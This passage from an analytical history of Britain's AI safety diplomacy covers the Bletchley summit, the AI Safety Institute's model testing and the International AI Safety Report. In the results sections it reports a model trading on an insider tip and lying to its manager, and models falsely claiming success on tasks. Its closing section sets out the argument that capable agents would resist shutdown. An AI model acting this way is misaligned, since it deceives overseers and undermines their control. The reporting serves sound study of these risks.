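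The best-known British opponent of inviting China was Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, who asked him to withdraw the invitation. She was "deeply disturbed" by it, wrote that China had used technology to oppress millions of people, and argued that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" (HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*). She wanted Britain to work with its allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). A week before the summit, Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, said that China had accepted but that he would wait and see whether its officials came (LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023)).

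Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, defended China's invitation in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He acknowledged that China was misusing surveillance technology horrifically, but argued that rules it had not signed would not be truly global and that excluding it from the talks would not slow its AI development.

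China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology. He offered more dialogue on safety but also asked that developing countries have a greater voice and that developers release AI to the public as open source (ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*). Other participants saw open release as one of the main dangers. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired one of the discussions, shared that worry about large models. He also proposed that every country have something like an AI safety institute and that the institutes form a network.

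Accounts differ on whether China attended the second day. Kinnard (2023), in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, reported for the Associated Press that China did not attend, because Britain had reserved that day for a small group of countries "with shared values". According to the South China Morning Post, Chinese officials attended both days but were not invited to a meeting on safety and security risks. On either account, Britain included China in the general agreement but left it out of the more practical talks. Truss's prediction is hard to check, because the Declaration contains very little that China could break.

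### What the signatories agreed

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with the benefits of AI, then covers risks in everyday settings such as housing, employment and justice. The signatories acknowledge that frontier AI has "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. They name misuse directly but describe loss of control as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They do not mention human extinction, which Sunak had raised in a speech a week earlier.

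Sunak had won his main point about language, since the United States, China and India had all signed a text containing the word "catastrophic". But a government could accept that catastrophe was possible without thinking it likely, which helped people with very different views to agree. Martin noticed three camps at the summit. Some delegates, like the computer scientist Stuart Russell, thought extinction was a looming danger. Others, including Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, were optimists. Martin put himself in a third group, who saw a series of separate and manageable security problems.

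Martin also feared that governments would spend too much of their limited effort on the most extreme risk. He recalled that a decade or two earlier they had prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and had paid less attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and foreign states steal data every day. He still defended the summit, because the engineers who built the early internet had not planned for people who would abuse it, and he thought a meeting like Bletchley might have helped. Both lessons are reasonable, and they are compatible as long as early work on catastrophic risk does not crowd out work on other risks.

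The Bletchley Declaration said that everyone had a role in making AI safe, but that developers of frontier AI had "a particularly strong responsibility", which included testing their systems. It encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The governments that signed it agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies in response, cooperating where they saw fit. They also agreed to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, a phrase from the title of the British government's March white paper.

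The Bletchley Declaration does not define catastrophic harm or specify how dangerous a model would have to be before anyone should stop work on it. It sets no tests for models and no duty to report accidents. The only date it gives is 2024, when the governments promised to meet again. It also leaves out military AI and the open release of models, a subject on which the participants disagreed sharply.

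In *The AI Safety Summit*, Baines described present uses of AI as "conspicuous by their absence" from the Declaration. This is a little too strong, because the signatories called bias, privacy and fairness critically important. But they welcomed others' work on these issues and limited their own agenda to frontier AI.

The Declaration is a political statement rather than a treaty, so it is not legally binding. It has no ratification procedure, no body to monitor compliance and no penalty for inaction. The governments mostly "affirm", "encourage" and "resolve", and in five places they qualify what they are offering with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The Declaration also does not specify what would count as a violation, so by Finnemore and Sikkink's standard it hardly works as a rule. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that it would have no real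 effect on how governments regulated AI. In her view, the EU's planned AI Act, President Biden's executive order and the G7's new code of conduct all had more substance.

The summit's defenders mostly accepted the critics' description of it but disputed the standard they judged it by. Martin thought the word "summit" had wrongly led people to expect leaders to argue over a legal text until four in the morning, when the event was really a conference. Baines pointed out that broad terms make consensus easier, and that these terms had brought in both the United States and China. Britain probably could not have obtained a stricter text from the same countries with so little time and so little to offer them in return.

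### Counting the signatories

The 28 countries made up about 15 per cent of the UN's 193 members, less than half the one-third share at which Finnemore and Sikkink expected a norm to reach its tipping point. The EU also signed, and counting all its members would add 21 states to the six already among the 28 (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain).

| Method of counting | States | Share of UN members |
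|---|---|---|
| Countries named in November 2023 | 28 | 14.5% |
| The same, with all EU members | 49 | 25.4% |
| The same, after New Zealand joined in October 2024 | 50 | 25.9% |
| Tipping point of one-third | about 64 | 33.3% |

Even the generous count falls about 15 states short. That count is probably too high, because a sentence at the end of the Declaration limits international organisations such as the EU to acting within their own legal powers, so a member state such as Poland or Greece could fairly say it was never asked to agree.

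The total was low more because Britain invited few governments than because any resisted. Of the 27 foreign governments on the guest list, only New Zealand did not join at the time, and Chile joined without having been on it. Britain had chosen governments that were likely to attend and agree, so the count does not show how many others would have done the same. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries present. Britain, Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation offered an £80 million programme to support AI work in Africa, but this aid gave poorer countries no say over frontier models.

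The United States and China, the critical states, both joined at the first attempt, although neither accepted any limit on its companies by doing so. Their participation is more impressive than the total number of states that joined.

### The agreement on testing

On the second day a smaller group agreed a statement on testing models before their release. The group included the EU, ten of the 28 countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten AI developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, the French company Mistral AI and Elon Musk's xAI. The other 18 countries that had signed the Declaration, including China, India and Brazil, did not join. Neither did the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent, which were on the summit's guest list.

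In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants agreed that someone other than the developer should evaluate frontier models for dangers to national security, public safety and society, before and after release. Governments accepted an "increasing role" in ensuring that models built in their own countries were tested this way. They planned to invest in testing expertise, share results where they safely could and work towards common standards. Britain contributed its new AI Safety Institute, which was to be ready in time for the next generation of models.

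British officials described the outcome more boldly than the statement justifies. In its summary as chair, the UK government wrote that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next models before release. The statement left developers responsible for designing and running safety tests, and most of the governments' promises in it begin with the word "plan". The companies did agree to support independent evaluation of their next models, but none promised to hold back a model that did badly.

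Perrigo found the deal "light on details". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised in June to give Britain early access, and Sunak did not explain what the new deal added. He also did not say whether governments would receive the models' weights or could only send the models questions and read the answers.

Even some participants confused this agreement with the Declaration. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, praised Britain for persuading China, Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign a joint commitment on testing before release, but the statement names none of them as participants. Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank that had advised British officials on parts of the summit, so he was well informed but also had some reason to see it as a success.

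The statement was vague, but it came closer than the Declaration to a usable norm, because it described something a responsible developer should do, and outsiders could later check whether the developer had done it. To get this more specific commitment, Britain had to settle for about a third as many countries, nearly all of them its allies or close partners.

### Britain beside Washington

President Biden sent Vice President Kamala Harris in his place, but his administration was prominent that week. He signed his executive order on the Monday, two days before the summit opened. On the Wednesday, while delegates were meeting at Bletchley, Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London, announcing an American AI safety institute and calling for action on "the full spectrum" of risks, beyond threats such as AI-designed bioweapons. The next day she said that her country's "bold action"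 should be "inspiring and instructive to other nations", Kinnard reported. She accepted Sunak's concern about catastrophe but placed it within a broader American agenda, closer to what the open letter had called for.

Several journalists concluded that the Americans had upstaged their hosts. Cleverly denied it, telling Perrigo that "this isn't about hoarding, this is about sharing". Martin suggested that the summit had given the White House a deadline, so that a smaller power had pushed a superpower into acting. Cuéllar also credited the summit with spurring other governments on. Neither offers evidence that Biden would have done less, or acted later, without the summit. The timing and the choice of London do suggest that American officials wanted something to show at the summit. If Britain's aim was to spread concern about AI safety, a large and competing American programme helped, and weakened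 only the claim that Britain was in the lead.

Before the summit, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) described a role for Britain as a broker between the United States, China, the EU and the technology companies. After the summit, Michael Frank argued in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that Britain was too close to the United States in security policy, research and commercial interests to become an independent arbiter, and that the EU and China might challenge it for the role.

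The summit gives some support to each view. British officials brought Chinese and American representatives to the same meeting when relations between their countries were poor, which required a host acceptable to both but not necessarily neutral. But Martin, who approved of the invitation to China, presumed that Sunak had got American consent first. When the talks turned to testing, Britain sided with its allies. It could bring rivals together to discuss general principles, but it could not judge between them. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* concluded that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's wish to lead, and might not do so again.

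### Two more summits

Participants also raised stronger measures than governments adopted. Several expected that voluntary commitments would eventually need to become legally binding. Some suggested that governments should presume certain models dangerous until their developers proved them safe, or begin testing models during training. Others wanted an infallible off-switch for AI that runs critical infrastructure. The UK government listed these ideas in its summary, and the participants agreed to discuss them again at later meetings.

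South Korea agreed to co-host a smaller, virtual summit with Britain in about six months, and France agreed to host the next full one. Outside commentators considered these agreements among the more useful results. Chatham House had suggested beforehand that it would be a good sign if a country with comparable strength in AI offered to host the next summit. Martin argued that bureaucracies and large technology companies need deadlines before they will act. Regular meetings would also give other governments a chance to take up the cause themselves, which no state had done for Hague's campaign against sexual violence in war.

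Britain would have less control over the agenda after Bletchley. At the summit, the South Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, had already called for an international AI organisation under the United Nations, which was not part of the British plan. France had a promising developer, Mistral AI, and a national strategy that favoured open-source models. CSIS expected South Korea and France to design agendas that suited their own aims for AI, as Britain had done.

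## The first state AI safety institute, 2023 to 2024

Britain launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley Park meeting. It kept control of the Institute, though it would have to share the later summits with other hosts. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* called the Institute a "global hub" and named the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind among its first partners. The Institute could examine the most advanced models itself if the companies let it.

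### From taskforce to institute

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology presented the Institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), to Parliament. The Frontier AI Taskforce became the Institute and kept its research team, its outside advisers and its chair, Ian Hogarth. The Institute left two of the Taskforce's jobs to the department's policy officials: finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities.

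DSIT defined the Institute's mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Its three functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out and encourage basic research on safety, and to pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. Competition law and worries about trade secrets limit what AI companies can tell one another, and the companies had no clear channel for sharing information with the government. Officials hoped that the Institute could act as a trusted go-between, with any sharing being voluntary.

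Ministers also had to justify the state doing this work. DSIT argued that developers tested their own models to no common standard and that outsiders could not verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also require secret knowledge. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan (2023) added that such tests could have legal consequences for private testers.

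The Institute was part of DSIT and had no legal powers of its own, so it could not make a company hand over a model, answer a question or delay a launch. DSIT wrote that the Institute was "not a regulator", that its evaluations were not pass-or-fail tests and that it would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The department acknowledged that the Institute's work would depend on access to frontier systems. The companies had promised such access to the Taskforce, and ministers would now "seek" it for the Institute.

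Ministers promised to fund the Institute each year at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money. They also promised it priority on the state's new computing facilities, including the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. However, no law established the Institute, so a later government could shrink or close it without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

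### Hiring from the companies

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the ministry employed one AI researcher, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The Institute had 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and more than 30 by May. In *AI Safety Institute* (2024), Hogarth hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of that year. He measured progress mainly by the staff's combined years of experience with frontier AI, which rose from 150 in November 2023 to 168 in January 2024.

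Some of the most senior recruits came from the companies whose models the Institute would test. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind and another at OpenAI, became a research director alongside two academics, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal. Jade Leung left OpenAI in October 2023 and later became the Institute's chief technology officer. Perrigo (2024) wrote in *Jade Leung* that she took a big pay cut. Since the government could not match the industry's salaries, Hogarth advertised the quality of the Institute's staff and the chance to join "a startup inside the government". In May 2024 the Institute also announced an office in San Francisco, to recruit abroad and work more closely with the Americans.

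The Institute also had close links with the security services. Its advisory board, which few private testing firms could have assembled, included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

### How the Institute tests a model

The fullest accounts of the method are AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024) and *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). The Institute cannot test every new model, so it first chooses those most likely to be dangerous. It judges this mainly by the amount of computing power used in training, because models trained with more tend to be more capable. It also considers how widely available a model will be. AISI admits that this approach could miss a dangerous system.

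The next step is to agree access with the developer. Testers usually send prompts to the model over a connection the company controls and do not receive the model's weights. For a thorough test, AISI wants further access, including a version of the model that the developer has not trained to refuse requests, the ability to train the model further, and discussions with the company's own testers. It also wants guarantees that the company will not log its questions, since a developer that had them could train later models to answer them well. In return, the Institute protects the company's secrets. It gives each main developer and each pre-release exercise a code name, and only staff on a named list can see the details.

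The Institute's testers concentrate on three kinds of risk. The first is misuse, mainly for cyber-attacks and for chemical or biological weapons. The second is the effect on people and society, such as manipulation or bad advice. The third is autonomy, which covers whether a model could copy itself, deceive people or help build more capable models, abilities that could contribute to a loss of control. The Institute also tests the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and in 2024 it reported that those it had tested were vulnerable.

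Before the model arrives, staff write down the experiments they will run and draft the report, leaving gaps for the results. This practice, which scientists call preregistration, saves time when a release is close and makes it harder to choose a method for its flattering or alarming results.

The tests themselves vary greatly in cost:

- **Automated questions.** The testers put hundreds of questions to the model, and a second model grades the answers using a marking scheme that experts have written. Human experts check the grader's work.
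- **Agent tasks.** The testers give the model software tools and a job with many steps. In a common form, "capture the flag", it must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system.
- **Expert probing.** Specialists spend time with the model, either working through a set scenario or pursuing a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, to see how far it can get.
- **Human studies.** Some people attempt a harmless substitute for a dangerous task with the model's help, and others use existing tools such as web search. The difference between them indicates how much the model would add to what a criminal could already do.

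AISI arranged its evaluations in three tiers because developers may allow little time before a launch. Automated tests take a few days, or up to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they show a worrying improvement over earlier models, staff spend another week or two adapting their tools to the model and consulting some experts. Only a large jump in ability or an alarming finding leads to full expert probing and human studies, which can take several more weeks.

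The tiers were still a pilot in October 2024, and AISI described them as its ideal. The first tier is the weak point, because if a quick test is wrongly reassuring, AISI never runs the slower tests. AISI listed this as an open scientific question. A model may also score low only because the testers failed to draw out an ability it has. AISI tries different prompts, tools and extra training to avoid this, but said it was far from being able to claim it had found the limit of what a determined user could achieve.

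AISI gives each developer the findings on its own model. If the testing takes place before release, the developer receives them before the launch if time allows. Officials use the results to inform policy, and AISI can share some of them with other governments. It publishes a selection, leaving out commercial secrets and material that bears on national security. It also keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the test.

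After receiving AISI's findings, a company could change its model, postpone the release or ignore them. AISI did not guarantee that its feedback was accurate, and it left the decision to the developer. It was still working out which results were dangerous enough to require action. Until governments and companies agreed on those thresholds, a company could accept every finding and still dispute what to do about it.

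### A tool for other testers

The Institute writes its tests with Inspect, a software library that it built for its own use and made freely available in May 2024. Inspect has ready-made components for prompting a model, holding a conversation over several turns, giving the model tools and having another model grade the answers. Testers can use these components to write new tests, and can run the same test on different models.

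According to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, Inspect was the first such platform that a state-backed body had released for wider use. By November some leading developers and other governments were using it, and the Institute released dozens of its tests to run on it. Shared software makes results easier to compare, although testers using Inspect can still choose different questions.

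### The first results

The earliest findings came from demonstrations for the delegates at Bletchley Park. In one, Institute staff gave 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and found that accuracy had risen from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2021 and 2023. They also compared language models with web search as help for attackers. In many cases the two gave users broadly the same information, but sometimes a model could coach a user through a problem, which a search engine could not do. The models were often wrong, which could leave a novice worse off.

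Other demonstrations concerned bias and deception. When a model was told that a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, it recommended a diplomatic career 93 per cent of the time. When told the parents were less affluent, it did so 13 per cent of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian. Apollo Research, a London firm, set up a model as a share trader at a fictional company in trouble and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70 per cent of the time and frequently lied to its manager about it. AISI cautioned that the demonstrations were meant to inform a broad audience and were not robust research. The trading demonstration used a single invented scenario, so it shows that such behaviour was possible but not how common it would be.

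AISI (2024) published its first technical results on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. It had tested five models already on public sale, identified only by colour. On more than 600 unpublished chemistry and biology questions, most of the models did about as well as human experts, who had up to an hour for each question and could search the web. The Yellow model gave incomplete answers more often than the experts did, and the Green model performed slightly worse than the experts.

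The result was striking, but the comparison included few human experts. Two answered the basic biology questions, and three answered those on advanced chemistry. The automatic grader almost never accepted an answer that human markers thought wrong, but it agreed with them much less on which answers were partly right. The questions also tested knowledge, and someone who can answer questions about laboratory work may still be unable to do it.

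The models did much worse at practical tasks. In computer security, the best solved more than half of 83 challenges written for school students but made little progress on 12 written for university students. Scores were similar on ten challenges that staff wrote themselves, which no model could have seen in training. In software work, the Purple and Blue models completed between 20 and 40 per cent of tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, but none of the longer ones, which could take a person up to 20 hours. They often planned well at first but failed to test their work, and sometimes falsely reported success.

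The Institute withheld the models' names, which protected its relations with the companies but made the results less useful to everyone else. Customers could not tell which model was weakest and avoid it, and ministers abroad could not ask its developer to explain. Each developer received the detailed findings on its own model.

### The dispute over early access

The models tested were already available to the public. Britain had presented testing before release as one of the main achievements of Bletchley, but in late April 2024 the news site Politico reported that most of the leading companies were not allowing it. According to a summary of the report in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the Institute before release, and only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had just released Claude 3, then the most powerful model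 available to the public.

Anthropic's Jack Clark defended the company, telling Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected that companies could not meet separate demands in every country, and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

It is harder to establish that the companies had broken a promise, because accounts of the promise differed. In June 2023 Sunak had announced early access from three companies. Hogarth wrote that nine had agreed at Bletchley to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) listed Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as having committed to pre-release access, but not Meta, which had joined the Bletchley statement on testing. That statement did not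 oblige any company to send a particular model to the British institute by a particular date. OpenAI and Anthropic had fallen short of what Sunak said they had promised, but they had not clearly broken a written commitment.

Hogarth disputed that the arrangement had failed. He wrote in May that the leading companies had shown "real engagement" and that the Institute had tested a frontier model before its release. Access improved over the following months. In June, according to company documentation quoted in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Anthropic let the Institute test a nearly finished version of its next model. The post suggests that the testers probably had very limited access, since Anthropic would otherwise have said so, and warns that users with more time might find dangers the testers had missed.

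Perrigo reported that by September the Institute had completed two pre-release tests. *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, which AISI published in November, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with the Institute and gives a total of 16 models tested. Embarrassment may have helped change the companies' conduct, but so may the Institute's growing competence or American involvement, and the timing alone cannot show which of these contributed.

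### The agreement with the United States

On 1 April 2024 Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, signed a memorandum between the British and American institutes. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model, explore exchanging staff, and share information where national law and their contracts allowed. Both governments would also seek similar partnerships with other countries.

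The summary describes almost every undertaking as something the partners "intend" to do. Raimondo was more forceful in the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024), saying of AI's dangers that "we're running at them". The agreement suited Britain well because at least one leading company preferred to deal with Washington, as Clegg's answer showed. If the two institutes worked together, a company could satisfy both at once, and Britain might see models it could not have obtained alone.

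The institutes had planned one joint test of a public model, but they soon went further and jointly tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. NIST, the American standards agency that housed the American institute, published the results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on 19 November and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* on 18 December. Each institute ran its own tests and compared each new model with several existing ones.

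| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British: "apprentice" cybersecurity tasks solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| British: software engineering tasks completed | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| British: general reasoning tasks completed | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |
| American: 40 public cybersecurity challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
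| American: score for improving another AI model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |

Neither model was dramatically better than its rivals. The upgraded Claude scored higher on most measures, though sometimes by too little to matter. The testers found that o1 performed about as well as the comparison models, except in cryptography, where it solved three American challenges that no other model had. The version of o1 they received had trouble using software tools, and NIST warned that a better-adapted version might score higher.

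The British cybersecurity results also show how much such scores can depend on the set-up. In November, none of the four models later compared with o1 scored above 36 per cent. A month later, one of them scored 46 per cent on what NIST described as a suite of the same size and make-up. The testers had changed their agent designs to suit o1, which may explain some of the difference. The increase of at least ten points was larger than Claude's seven-point lead over its rivals in November.

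The British institute did not publish its findings on biology. The American institute found that the upgraded Claude did worse than human experts on most sets of research questions, but sometimes did better when it could use specialist software.

Anthropic and OpenAI received the results before they released the models. The public saw the findings four weeks after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's. NIST's summaries are good evidence that the two states could gain access to the models and work together. The summaries do not record any change that either company made in response, so they are poor evidence that testing made the models safer.

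### Expertise as a diplomatic resource

Britain's case for AI safety had rested largely on warnings from company heads and a few well-known scientists. With its own researchers, the government could produce some of the evidence itself. It could also share test results with governments that lacked such researchers, lend them staff and give them software. It could help define the problem too, through the Institute's staff, who ran the secretariat for Bengio's scientific report and had visited Seoul twice by early February 2024 to help prepare the next summit.

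Finnemore and Sikkink's point about professional training suggests why this could matter more than a declaration. Model testing barely existed as a profession in 2023. By hiring early and publishing its methods, Britain could influence what later testers regarded as normal practice, including whether states should check models for catastrophic risks before release. Other governments soon founded institutes, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described the British one as a blueprint.

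*Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, reported that both Washington and Brussels respected the Institute. It quoted a specialist, Bradley, who called the American partnership "very robust" and attributed it to Britain's membership of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of five English-speaking countries. An equally skilled institute outside that group might have found it harder to exchange sensitive results with the Americans. Bradley also doubted that any single outside tester could set standards for the world.

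### Testing on goodwill

The Ada Lovelace Institute spoke to dozens of specialists in industry, universities and campaign groups, and argued that the British arrangement could not assure anyone that AI was safe. One problem was that a developer can train a model on the test questions. Another was that a small change to a model after testing can alter its behaviour, so the version the AI Safety Institute examines may differ from the one the public gets. Safety also depends on the product and its users, so a test of GPT-4 reveals little about whether a medical app built on it is safe.

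The Ada Lovelace Institute's main objection was that the AI Safety Institute lacked power. It compared the arrangement to testing medicines by standards that the drug company sets, with no regulator able to refuse approval. It wanted Parliament to give the AI Safety Institute the power to demand models, training data and documents, and to give both that institute and other regulators the power to block dangerous releases. It estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and suggested that fees on the industry might have to pay for AI regulation.

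The Ada Lovelace Institute went too far in saying that testing is "only meaningful" if the state can block a release. A government that learns early what new models can do can prepare its defences, and a developer may fix a fault it did not know about. But the objection is hard to answer where the AI Safety Institute is supposed to check the companies. A company with a worrying model has the most reason to withhold it, and a tester that needs access to future models has a reason to be tactful about the current ones. The AI Safety Institute's dependence on former company staff, and its plans to borrow more staff from companies, could make this worse, although people from the industry were also the most likely to notice what a company had left out. None of this proves that the AI Safety Institute softened a finding, but outsiders could not easily tell, because it chose which results to publish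 and kept its methods confidential.

Legal powers would also have had drawbacks. Companies that had refused to hand over their weights might have offered only the minimum the law required, or released their models later in Britain than elsewhere. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought a market of nearly 70 million people gave Britain enough leverage to make access a condition of doing business, but it also recommended acting in step with the United States and the EU.

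By November 2024 the new Labour government planned to give the Institute a basis in law. AISI welcomed this as a critical step towards "the power and independence required" for its work.

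## The international scientific report, 2023 to 2026

Delegates at Bletchley Park disagreed about how dangerous advanced AI was, and Sunak had argued that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Britain therefore wanted a shared account of the evidence before governments negotiated over rules, and thirty governments agreed to support one. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead the work. By February 2026 his teams had produced an interim version, two full editions and two shorter updates of what is now the International AI Safety Report (the Report).

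### Science before negotiation

Governments that accept the same description of a danger can argue about what to do rather than whether it exists. Climate diplomacy offered a precedent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that assesses published research for governments, issued its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later. When the UK government announced the principles for Bengio's work in February 2024, it said bodies such as the IPCC had inspired them.

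An assessment also suited Britain, which had little leverage. The United States and China could each nominate an expert without changing a law, and Britain could supply the staff from its new institute.

Like the IPCC, Bengio's teams summarise existing research instead of doing their own, describe where experts disagree and make no policy recommendations. They differ from the IPCC most in how they finalise the text.

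### Who decides the wording

Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio, as chair, decides the scope, chooses the writers and approves the final wording. Because the field moves quickly, the writers may cite work that has not been peer reviewed if it is of high quality.

Each participating government nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel. The UN and the EU also have members, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, has been represented since the first full edition. The original thirty countries included Mexico and New Zealand, neither of which had signed the Declaration at Bletchley. The panel meets at least twice while each report is being written and comments on drafts. Members can ask for changes but cannot insist on them. If they still disagree after their meetings, Bengio decides, and those who object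 can ask him to note their views in a footnote or an appendix.

Ireland recorded a dissent at the end of the interim report of May 2024 (Bengio 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*). Its nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, complained that the tone was "excessively negative" and might make policymakers think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also asked for more on social effects, human rights and regulation. No other country recorded a dissent in that report, and the two full editions since have no section for differing views. The other members may have been satisfied, or may have seen little point in a protest that could not change the text.

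The expert panel is not fully independent of governments. Many of its members have been academics, and Japan chose a scientist from Sony, but the first American nominee worked at the Department of Commerce and the Emirati nominee worked in the prime minister's office.

Britain influences the report mainly through the secretariat, which the AI Safety Institute shares with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec. The secretariat collects the panel's comments, coordinates edits and advises the chair on whom to appoint and how to make the text useful to policymakers. The British Crown owns the copyright. Bengio also sat on the Institute's advisory board, so he was chairing an independent assessment with staff from a body he advised. He wrote that ministers had agreed to give the scientists complete independence. There is no evidence that officials altered a finding, but the rules contain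 no outside check that would reveal such a change.

At the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and any of them can hold up a sentence. This is slow and can weaken the wording, but it makes the findings hard for governments to disown later. Bengio's team finished the interim report about six months after the summit and could write things that some governments would have resisted. But a minister who dislikes a finding can reply that their government never agreed to it, and each edition carries a disclaimer to that effect.

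*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an Oxford proposal for a scientific panel that the UN was then planning, proposed a possible compromise. An advisory council could amend the text if two-thirds of its members supported the change, and it would approve the finished report by consensus, or by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed.

### Five publications in under two years

| Edition | Experts | Countries on the panel | Main features |
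|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 75 | 30 | Written without input from companies |
| First full report, January 2025 | 96 | 30 | Companies review drafts; more on openly released models |
| First update, October 2025 | not stated | 30 | New capabilities and their risks |
| Second update, November 2025 | not stated | 30 | Safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report, February 2026 | over 100 | 29 | Narrower focus on risks at the frontier |

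Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. He let them review the next edition, Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, because they were doing much of the research he needed to describe. The reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

That edition was out of date before it appeared. Work on it stopped on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had beaten every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. In a note at the front, Bengio admitted that until recently he had thought one of these results was out of reach, and warned that AI had gained capabilities since his colleagues assessed the risks.

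The two updates of late 2025 were an attempt to keep up with advances in AI. The first, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), *International AI Safety Report 2025*, reported that in a year the tasks AI agents could complete half the time had grown from those that would take a person 18 minutes to those that would take over two hours. The second, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), *International AI Safety Report 2025*, covered safeguards. It reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's defences about half the time, and that at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

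Bengio narrowed the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The report dropped the earlier coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly because the UN's new panel was to cover broader concerns. It kept labour markets and added a section on human autonomy, so it still covered more than catastrophic risks. Ireland had asked in 2024 for more on society and rights, but the 2026 report covered several of those topics less than before.

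### Loss of control, edition by edition

The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, published by Yoshua Bengio's team in May 2024, described scenarios in which "society can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even once the harm was clear. It found broad agreement that existing systems posed no significant risk of this kind. The case for worrying about future systems rested largely on mathematical models. An agent with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if nobody can switch it off, so a sufficiently good planner has a reason to resist interference. But most of these models assume that an AI system's goal is chosen at random, whereas developers have considerable influence over what their systems pursue. The report called the evidence from more realistic settings weak. It added that losing control need not be catastrophic, since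 computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

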